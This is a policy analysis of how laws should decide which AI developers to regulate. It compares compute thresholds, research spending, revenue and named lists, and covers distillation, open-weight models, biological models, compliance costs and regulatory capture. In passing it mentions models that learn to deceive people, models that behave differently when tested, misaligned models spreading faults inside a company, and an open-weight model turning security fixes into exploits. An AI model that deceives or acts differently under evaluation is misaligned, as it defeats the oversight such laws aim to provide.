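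The final training run for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month after R1, is a fairer comparison for DeepSeek's $5.6 million than American companies' total spending, which many commentators used. Anthropic said that run cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so DeepSeek spent perhaps a fifth or a tenth as much. Anthropic's whole compute bill for the first half of 2025 was $2.3 billion, more than 400 times DeepSeek's figure, but that included experiments and service to customers.

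R1 was also released 130 days behind the best closed models, by Raschka's estimate, a longer lag than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had in 2024. It therefore supports the claim that matching existing models is cheap, but it gives little reason to think that DeepSeek could have reached that level first for $5.6 million.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competitors in their terms of use.

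Few people dispute that distillation happens, but sources disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress it explains. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

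How long the leaders' advantage lasts depends partly on how much followers rely on distillation. If distillation is the main reason followers catch up, they need a leader to copy, and American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking bulk copying. If it is one reason among several, blocking it would gain less time, and a Chinese company might eventually take the lead.

Scores from autumn 2026 somewhat support the second view. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its main index, according to Willison (2026). Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi, at 58. A model trained only to imitate one of the three that scored 53 would be unlikely to beat all of them. But Moonshot could have trained Kimi on outputs from several models and then added its own reinforcement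 learning, so the scores don't rule out a large role for distillation.

### Do the gravest risks appear first at the frontier?

If "frontier" means the most capable models, a danger that comes from greater capability will almost by definition appear there first. The evidence on hacking is consistent with this: in AISI's tests since 2023, the most capable models have always been closed ones. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. The claim is weaker if "frontier" means the largest training runs, as some of Anthropic's 2026 models showed. It may not hold at all for specialised biological models, which need much less compute.

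A dangerous capability may also appear first in a frontier model but do the most damage later, through models behind the frontier. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker, but it can't do this once people have downloaded the weights. Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes to its Firefox browser before all users receive the update. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model half a year behind the best, turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Rules confined to the leading companies would have covered this capability when it first appeared in a closed model, but not when it became available for anyone to download.

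### How many firms are at the frontier?

Toner and Fist distinguished a "thin" frontier, which includes only models with unprecedented abilities, from a "thicker" one that also includes models somewhat behind. The number of frontier firms depends on which definition a regulator uses and on what it measures.

| Criterion | Firms | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Most chips in use, end of 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | 5 |
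| Seven largest known training runs, December 2026 | OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Meta, Google | 4 |
| Within 5 points of the best on Epoch AI's index, May 2026 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta | 4 |
| Within 5 points of the best on Artificial Analysis' index, autumn 2026 | Anthropic, Moonshot, OpenAI, Google | at least 4 |

The two indexes use different scales, so five points on one are not equivalent to five on the other. Capability is the best criterion here because the argument concerns dangerous abilities. By the most recent capability count, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot are at the frontier. A legislator who relied on spending or training compute would have left out Moonshot, and the list of the largest known training runs also omits Anthropic. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic meet both capability criteria.

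High training costs keep the group that first reaches a new level of capability small, so rules for that group can catch most new dangers when they appear. But other developers match the leaders' general ability about three or four months after public release, and their hacking skills after about half a year. California's Department of Technology will review the state's definitions only once a year.

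## Should obligations attach to companies instead of models?

Most of the money behind a frontier model pays for research and experiments, not the final training run. A law could therefore apply to companies based on their research budgets instead of the size of their models. Dean Ball, who had criticised compute thresholds after the veto of SB 1047, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argued that a law on frontier AI should cover large-scale AI developers and address everything risky those companies do. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ziosi and colleagues list him as now working at OpenAI, one of the few companies that such a law would certainly cover.

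### The case against model and use triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law uses proxies all the time, but argue that training compute is a poor one and is getting worse. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's prediction that the proxy would degrade.

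They also doubt that legislators can define training compute clearly enough. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training, and the total would no longer distinguish strong models from weak ones. In their hardest case, a developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the law covers the new model, and whether the answer changes if human researchers contributed to the discovery. States could decide differently, so a model might have obligations in one state and none in another.

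A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid these puzzles, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is premature. Researchers still disagree about which behaviours are dangerous and how to measure them, and one purpose of the law is to find out. Such a trigger would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. In a note, however, they accept that a law might cover any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities, if legislators draft the clause cautiously.

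Some people would rather regulate the uses of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Its wording was so broad that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. Such a law burdens far more companies than one that covers only frontier developers. It also does little about a model that has learned during training to deceive people, since customers usually can't detect the problem and may be its victims.

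### Risks that belong to the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many risks come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. For example, a company might protect its models well but fail to stop a foreign government from stealing an algorithm that makes equally powerful models possible. It might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or secretly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent such failures.

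Internal use creates other risks. If a company runs a powerful model only for itself, perhaps to trade on financial markets, the danger depends partly on the staff, strategies and other software involved. A company might also use a misaligned model (one that does not behave as its developer intended) to train new models or watch for intruders, so a fault could spread through everything the company builds. Two models can also be more dangerous together. A capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons might work with a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Hundreds of small models can also work in parallel on one task, even if each model's training compute is too low to reach a threshold.

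The Hugging Face incident began during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, which shows why a company's conduct during development matters. However, an entity-based trigger alone would probably not have made the incident reportable in California. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessors concentrate on models and typically can't see a company's internal processes, its governance or the systems it uses only internally.

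Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Many American banking rules apply to the bank itself, because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. American law instead regulates medicines one by one, since a medicine doesn't usually become riskier because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks suits a developer that runs its own models and keeps adjusting them. It fits open-weight models less well, because the developer can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

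Rules for the whole company also avoid the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and adjust their models, so a duty to report on each new one requires a line between new models and minor changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems. The company might also have to disclose any decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

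These arguments concern a law's obligations, however, and a law can impose company-wide obligations without an entity-based trigger, as California's SB 53 does. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a developer that meets both the compute test and the revenue test must publish how it governs itself, protects its models' parameters and manages the risks of internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this design as a possible intermediate step, but point out that it keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute trigger. Their case for an entity-based trigger therefore depends on whether legislators can find a measure that works better for companies than training compute does for models.

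### Five measures of a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research to build broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer it only as an illustration, and say that legislators could choose a different sum or count only spending on compute. A law could also use revenue, market value or a list of named firms.

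**Revenue** measures how much a company sells, and so roughly how much it can afford to spend on compliance. It is the easiest measure to verify because auditors and tax authorities already check it. But it doesn't measure a company's AI work, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned against general company measures for this reason. Such measures can cover a huge company in another industry that is merely exploring AI, and miss an influential developer such as DeepSeek. Even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were fairly small in 2025 by some conventional measures, such as head count.

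**AI research spending** tracks the effort a company puts into building better models. A threshold based on this spending largely avoids the California report's objection, because it ignores the rest of a company's business. It would also have covered Anthropic in 2026 regardless of how efficiently the company trained each model. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, so if an eighth of that went to research, its research spending passed $1 billion in six months. Companies set research budgets in advance, so obligations can begin before a training run does.

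Research spending is harder to verify than revenue. A company that makes chips, robots and language models has to decide how much of each engineer's salary counts, and a regulator would need its internal accounts to check. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that there was no standard method for deciding which activities to count, and that the only openly available guidelines came from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition also depends on whether the research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing something like human reasoning, and a regulator can't leave that judgement to the company. The California report cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may achieve little if each company decides alone whether it applies.

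**Total compute** tracks how much a company could train and run. Cloud providers and data-centre owners can confirm it without seeing the company's accounts. At the $1.70 per chip-hour estimated earlier for Anthropic, $1 billion would rent about 67,000 H100s for a year. Legislators would have to count the chips a company uses, whether it owns or rents them. If they counted only owned chips, they would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs, and cover cloud companies whose customers do the training.

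A company's total compute includes chips used to answer customers' questions or do unrelated work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to separate out these uses. A company would log the chip-hours of every task, classify each task by whether it helps make AI more capable, publish the totals and have an outside auditor check them. They admit that they can't precisely define research that increases capability, and that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat. With stronger auditing, they think the error could be kept to about 6%.

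**Market value** tracks what investors expect a company to earn. Anyone can look it up for a listed company, but a private company has only the valuation from its last funding round. Market value can also change for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct. Nvidia lost 17% of its value in a day after DeepSeek released R1, and a developer near a market-value threshold could gain or lose its obligations just as suddenly. None of the laws and bills described earlier uses this measure.

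**A list of named firms** depends on the judgement of whoever writes it. Anyone can easily check which firms are covered, and officials can include a small but capable developer that every financial measure would miss. But the list becomes outdated between revisions. A list from 2023 would probably have named OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, the companies that Ball thought the executive order was for. By autumn 2026 it would have lacked Moonshot, whose best model was close to the leading ones. Officials could also use a list to punish a company they disliked or spare one they favoured, unless they had to follow published criteria.

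### Four test cases

Four invented companies show where these measures fail. The first is a laboratory that has no product and spends $2 billion of its investors' money on research each year. The second is a conglomerate with $80 billion in revenue and a small AI unit. It uses most of its chips to recommend products in its online shop. The third is a foreign developer that gives away the weights of a model almost as good as the best. The fourth is a firm that split into two equal companies with the same owners. The revenue and spending thresholds in the table come from SB 53 and SB 27, and the other thresholds are invented.

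| Measure and threshold | Laboratory with no product | Conglomerate with a small AI unit | Foreign open-weight developer | Each half of the split firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $500 million | missed (none) | wrongly caught ($80 billion) | missed ($200 million) | missed ($450 million) |
| AI research spending, $1 billion | caught ($2 billion) | rightly left out ($60 million) | missed ($300 million) | missed ($800 million) |
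| Compute in use, 50,000 H100s | caught (100,000) | wrongly caught (60,000) | missed (15,000) | missed (45,000) |
| Market value, $20 billion | caught ($25 billion) | wrongly caught ($100 billion) | missed ($10 billion) | missed ($15 billion) |
| Named list | caught if officials know of it | rightly left out | caught if officials name it | new company missed until officials add it |

Research spending is the best of the four numerical measures because it classifies both the laboratory and the conglomerate correctly. The law can easily cover the split firm by adding together companies under common control, as SB 53 does for revenue. Combined, the two halves exceed every numerical threshold in the table.

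Foreign developers are the hardest case. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost roughly $8 million in chip rental, so a spending threshold low enough to cover every such developer would also cover many ordinary start-ups. Officials can put a foreign developer on a list, but enforcement would still be difficult, because a regulator in California can't easily inspect accounts in Beijing, and a company that gives its model away may have no local business to penalise.

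### Joining two tests with "and" or "or"

Each measure has its own flaws, so legislators often combine a test of the company with a test of its models. California's legislators added a revenue test to SB 53's compute test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California State Assembly. New York and Illinois adopted the same two tests, while SB 27 combines a compute test with a test of research spending instead of revenue.

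The company test keeps a law from spreading to small firms as compute gets cheaper, and puts the heavier duties on companies that can afford them. The model test covers only companies that train large models, so it excludes the conglomerate in the example. It also gives a court a specific fact to check, which is easier than arguing about the purpose of a research programme.

Suppose 40 companies pass a revenue test, 12 pass a compute test and eight pass both. The law covers eight companies if it joins the tests with "and", or 44 (40 + 12 − 8) if it joins them with "or".

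| Type of company | Number | Covered under "and" | Covered under "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with a model above the compute threshold | 8 | yes | yes |
| Large, with no such model | 32 | no | yes |
| Small, with a model above the compute threshold | 4 | no | yes |

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that meet both a compute threshold and a company-level threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. A company can avoid those duties by staying below either one, so a rich laboratory that trains its models efficiently can escape SB 53 altogether. If meeting either threshold were enough to trigger the duties, a company would have to stay below both to escape, and an outdated compute threshold would do less harm because the company-level test would still apply.

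Using "or" would also cover the 32 large companies with no large model. It therefore works badly with a revenue test, but it could work with a narrower company test. If only ten companies spend more than $1 billion on AI research, and eight of them are among the 12 that pass the compute test, "or" covers 10 + 12 − 8 = 14 companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for either version.

Unlike Ball and Ramakrishnan, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They think compute comes closest to a clear, measurable and verifiable standard that correlates with risk. To protect small businesses, they suggest exemptions and lighter tiers of duties. Exempting small firms is logically the same as covering only developers that are both above the compute threshold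 and not small, but it can differ in practice because the law may require a developer to prove that it qualifies for the exemption.

Arnold and Bernardo would also pair compute with tests of capability, which track risk more closely. A law could cover any developer that is large and has trained a model above the threshold, or any developer whose model has shown a specified dangerous ability. The second condition resembles the exception in Ball and Ramakrishnan's note. It would cover the foreign developer in the example if its model had that ability, though regulators would still need an easy way to decide which small developers' models to test.

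### Small developers, wasted money and evasion

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if small firms can build dangerous models. But they argue that the leading developers will still pose risks of their own, so a law about them will be necessary even if it isn't sufficient. For dangerous models behind the frontier, they say they have no "very good answer". A second entity-based law might work if only a few firms build such models. If many do, they favour massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly using frontier models. They are wary of restricting who may possess a model, because this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Their approach therefore leaves the hardest part of the problem to other laws.

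Another objection is that spending a lot of money doesn't make a company dangerous. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI trained Grok 4 with far more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower. Research spending is still a reasonable guide to who should look for dangers and report them, because wrongly including a company costs it little. If a compliance programme costs $5 million a year, it adds 0.5% to a $1 billion research budget. But a law that stops a company from releasing a model should rely on tests of that model, not on the company's spending.

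A company might also rearrange its accounts to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Labour law can treat closely integrated companies as one employer, and banking regulators check whether separate firms are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so they expect evasion attempts to be obvious. Their argument is convincing for a firm that splits itself in two, but less so for deals between independent companies. Lifland and colleagues worry about start-ups that could do AI research with a large developer's newest model, and these start-ups need not share an owner with that developer.

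Audits would help, but *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that they have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Lifland and colleagues also found weaknesses in how SB 27 would check its cap on research compute. Each developer could choose how to measure its compute, and independent verification would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap took effect.

Small manipulations, however, matter only for companies near the threshold. A company that can hide 30% of its research spending can escape a $1 billion threshold only if it actually spends less than about $1.43 billion. Legislators can therefore keep the leading companies covered by setting the threshold well below what those companies spend.

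A company that spends $990 million has a reason to stop there if the new duties would cost more than the extra research is worth. Compute thresholds create the same incentive, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to keep their models just below the threshold. The incentive is stronger for companies that are content to follow than for those that want to lead. Anthropic's compute spending has grown so quickly since 2023 that a rival that froze its research budget would probably fall behind. Legislators could weaken the incentive by phasing in duties as spending rises or by averaging spending over several years.

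Budgets that grow this fast will also make a spending threshold outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need revision less often than a compute threshold, and they are probably right. As budgets rise, an old spending threshold covers more mid-sized companies but still covers the leaders, whereas better algorithms can take a leader's models below an old compute threshold. A spending threshold would lose this advantage if AI made research so cheap that a company could reach the frontier for less than $1 billion a year.

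## What are the risks of regulating only the leading labs?

A law that applied only to companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research would cover perhaps five to ten American firms. It would be fairly cheap to run, but it would exempt everyone else, including a company that reaches the same capability as the covered firms half a year later, a laboratory that builds a small model for biology, and a developer based abroad.

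### The case for covering few companies

Governments are short of people who can test an AI model for dangerous abilities. A regulator with 60 such specialists could assign ten to each of six developers, but if the law covered 300 developers, the regulator would have only one specialist for every five.

Concentrating regulation on the leading labs matters most while nobody is sure what the risks are. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan describe reducing this uncertainty as "arguably the chief task, at least for now" of a law on frontier AI. The leading labs are the best place to do it. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield points out that researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but can't rebuild the largest AI models to run experiments on them. A few companies hold much of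 the information a regulator needs, and the regulator needs legal powers over those companies to get it.

The leading firms can also afford the cost of compliance, even under a much broader bill. California's AB 1018 would have regulated automated systems that make consequential decisions about people. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, reports that the state's water board warned that the bill could cover Excel workbooks. Rinehart used four language models to estimate that compliance would cost $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so $6 million is about an hour and a half of its revenue. Spread over ten years, the same sum would take 30% of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $2 million a year.

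Legislators have found this argument persuasive. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act, said the bill recognises that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An early draft of California's SB 53 gave small firms stronger protection. It let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, but not extend it to poorly resourced developers or to those well behind the frontier, according to *SB 53 FAQs*. That limit would have reassured start-ups, but it would also have stopped the Attorney General from adding a small company whose model turned out to be dangerous.

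### Followers and open-weight models

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about six months in hacking skill. A law that covers only the leading labs would not apply to a lab that later matches their current models and publishes the weights, and no regulator can recall the copies.

Defenders of narrow coverage reply that the rules would at least give everyone else a warning. Six months' warning is long enough to repair many software flaws, but usually too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

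Slowing the leading labs could give the public less time to prepare before other developers match their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X that Anthropic would prefer a form of pacing that slows the very best models without constraining the companies catching up. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January, a follower matches it in July, and the law delays the leader's release until March. The public then has four months instead of six with the leader's model before the follower's arrives. If government evaluators saw the model in January, they still have six months to prepare, so the delay does little harm as long as they share what they learn with the people who run hospitals and power grids. The delay may also slow a follower that relies on distillation, since it can't train on the outputs of a model before it has access to it.

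In the same post, Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier, which he understands to be the Trump administration's approach. This is a sensible answer to the problem, but it means regulating more than the leading labs. Testing a model before its weights are published is a regulator's last chance to prevent the harm, so the requirement has to cover labs behind the leaders too.

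### Specialised models for biology

A compute threshold could miss a specialised biological model, which needs far less compute than a general one. Under Anthropic's federal proposal, as Amodei describes it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers, including biological weapons. A general chatbot above the threshold would have to be tested for this danger, but a smaller model designed specifically for biology would not.

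There is good evidence that these models can be useful even when trained with little compute, but much less evidence that they are dangerous. The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, trained its DNA model Evo 2 on about 9 trillion letters of genetic code. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, so by the formula in the first section its training took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the American threshold. Researchers have since used Evo models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. Designing these viruses is a long way from helping a terrorist make a human pathogen, which also takes materials and laboratory skill. But it suggests that a regulator would learn nothing about this kind of model from a threshold of 10^26, or even 10^25.

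A separate rule could cover most of the gap if its duties were light. The 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models would have included Evo 2. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs only about $140,000, which many university groups can afford, so expensive duties would fall on ordinary research. Legislators could instead base the rule on training data. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, and a rule could require further tests only for models trained on such viruses. Someone with the weights could still add the missing data by fine-tuning, so companies that make DNA to order would also need to check their customers' orders.

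### Foreign developers

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have applied to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trained a large enough model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A Chinese company with American customers could therefore have been covered. But the compute threshold would have excluded Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the enforcement problem described in the previous section would remain.

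Hadfield's answer is to put part of the duty on buyers. In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models before offering them in a country. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and data it had used, where the data came from, what tests it had run and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. It would not have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that bought the model or services based on it would have to check the registration, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work. An unregistered foreign developer would then lose its commercial customers, even if no court could enforce the rule against it.

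The same check would let a government quickly halt the use of a model. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend the affected models' registrations, and buyers would have to stop using those models. Hadfield suggests that software might verify a model's registration each time a customer's program calls the model.

This would work well for models that companies sell as an online service, but less well for open-weight models, which a business can download and run on its own computers without buying anything. Hadfield leaves open whether to require a check in that case. A criminal would ignore the requirement either way. Governments may have to rely on agreements with one another to deal with models that foreign developers give away. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with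 China on safety while keeping its export controls, and welcomes a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents.

### Talent and customers

Heavy legal duties could make the leading laboratories less attractive to employees and customers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and its new safeguards have used a meaningful amount of compute. Researchers who dislike waiting for approvals might move to a company the law doesn't cover, and customers might leave if a rival's model arrives sooner or refuses fewer requests.

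Amodei thinks the effect is often the opposite. He writes in his November essay that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in a practice after a few candidates turned them down over it. He says customers sometimes behave similarly. This testimony is useful, but Amodei mostly hears from people who chose Anthropic, and people put off by its precautions had less reason to tell him.

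Two other things limit the problem. Uncovered firms have much less compute to offer researchers, and under a revenue test, a firm that wins enough customers from the leaders eventually becomes covered too. But that test would not cover a small firm that hires a few excellent researchers and sells very little, which is a reason to look at research spending or at the models themselves.

### What compliance costs

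Few estimates of compliance costs have been published, and most concern other laws. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the free-market think tank AEI, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author, Will Rinehart, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours companies would need to comply with California's privacy rules and a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The version on the forum LessWrong reports that the models consistently predicted much higher costs. Language models' predictions are weak evidence of what companies would actually spend, and Rinehart's figures for AB 1018 have the same weakness.

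The most relevant official figure for frontier developers is still the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of roughly 330 hours of reporting a year per company. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $33,000 a year. Even ten times that would be a minor expense for any company able to pay for a 10^26-operation training run.

Delaying a model's release could cost a lab far more than the paperwork would. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If a new model would have raised that by 5%, holding it back for a month would cost the company about $136 million in revenue.

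### Who would capture the regulator?

Regulatory capture means that a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself instead of the public. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accuses Amodei of this and argues that stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Darren Kimura, an executive, had doubts about OpenAI's request for stricter rules. Kimura explains that a large company can absorb the cost of new safeguards, while its competitors may not be able to.

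Supporters of narrow rules reply that the rules would not burden the competitors. Amodei says Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Mowshowitz similarly says the meaningful restrictions in California's AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier laboratories and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

The two sides are describing laws of different scope. If a duty costs every covered company $5 million a year, a law that covers only companies with over $1 billion in research spending would cost a start-up with a $50 million budget nothing. A law that covers anyone who trains a model above 10^25 operations could cost that start-up a tenth of its budget, but only a tiny share of the leaders' budgets. David Sacks accepts the distinction, writing in a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced that some of the ideas in Anthropic's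 draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

California's SB 53 spares small firms less than Amodei claims. He wrote that it exempts companies below its revenue threshold entirely, but the law firm ZwillGen explains that smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports. Neither side says much about companies between the small firms and the largest labs. A developer with $600 million in revenue is above California's threshold but earns about a fiftieth of what Anthropic does. The $5 million duty would cost it 0.8% of its revenue, compared with about 0.015% for Anthropic. Even a narrow law can therefore favour the top three companies over the fifth or sixth.

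Leading companies can also capture a regulator by keeping the rules on themselves weak. In October 2026, *Politico* published a leaked draft of Anthropic's federal bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and said it arguably made it legally harder than it already was to prevent a dangerous release. Hashim feared that passing the bill would prevent stronger legislation. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) made a similar complaint about OpenAI's proposal. It found that the proposal covered in detail how federal law would override state laws, but had far less on how to measure models, where to set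 thresholds or who would do the assessments.

Narrow coverage protects small rivals from expensive rules, but it doesn't stop the leaders from writing weak ones. It may even help them, because a regulator that deals with only six companies will depend on those six for most of its information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that developers advise on the standards while a government authority sets and enforces them. The penalties are also small for a company like Anthropic, which earns $3 million in about 50 minutes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives maximums of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

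In September, Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but not to seek an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" or an approval process that would replace product liability, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability has the advantage of applying to developers of any size without a threshold. But a small developer can't pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. A legislature can also use both approval and liability. The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft before Congress, combines government testing with liability for unintended actions that a developer's models take against third parties.

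### Tiered obligations

Legislators can answer several of these objections by giving light duties to many developers and heavy ones to a few. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three tiers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A large developer would need a competent third party to certify only that it followed its safety framework, while a very large developer would need licensed verifiers to judge whether its safety practices were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

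The two upper tiers depend on how much a developer and its affiliates have spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, a period long enough to make it hard to avoid them by moving costs from one year to the next. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts spending on security and evaluation toward this total, so a company that spends more on safety reaches the more heavily regulated tiers sooner. Legislators could exclude those costs, but companies would then have a reason to label other work as safety.

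All three of the act's tiers started at 10^26 operations, so it would have missed biological models and developers that follow the leaders using less compute. A better design would have a much lower bottom tier. If each of the 324 models that Epoch AI had counted above 10^23 operations came from a different company, and each company spent $33,000 a year on reporting, the total would be about $11 million a year.

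| Tier | Whom it covers | Likely cost | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and incident reports | developers above about 10^23 operations, including makers of biological models | about $33,000 a year per company, on the Commerce Department's hours | developers who don't register, and dangers that nobody has tested for |
| Safety framework with outside certification | large developers | no reliable estimate; staff time and a certifier's fee | a company that faithfully follows an inadequate framework |
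| Testing and outside evaluators | the few leading developers, plus open-weight models near the frontier | perhaps over $100 million for each month of delay to a leading model | models that behave differently in tests, and foreign developers who refuse |
| Power to add or suspend a model | any model that proves dangerous | little until an official uses it; then possibly the model's whole revenue | weights that people have already downloaded |

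There aren't yet enough evaluators for the top tier, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to do the testing first. Yet the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A developer that hires in a hurry may end up with an auditor who lacks experience or depends on the developer's fees. Of the three federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations.

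The power to add or suspend a model is the least burdensome part of the design and does the most to correct a badly placed threshold, but it has to take effect early. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models currently trail closed models by six or seven months in hacking skill, so an ability that appeared in a closed model on the day the act passed could be available in open-weight models for nearly a year before routine testing began.
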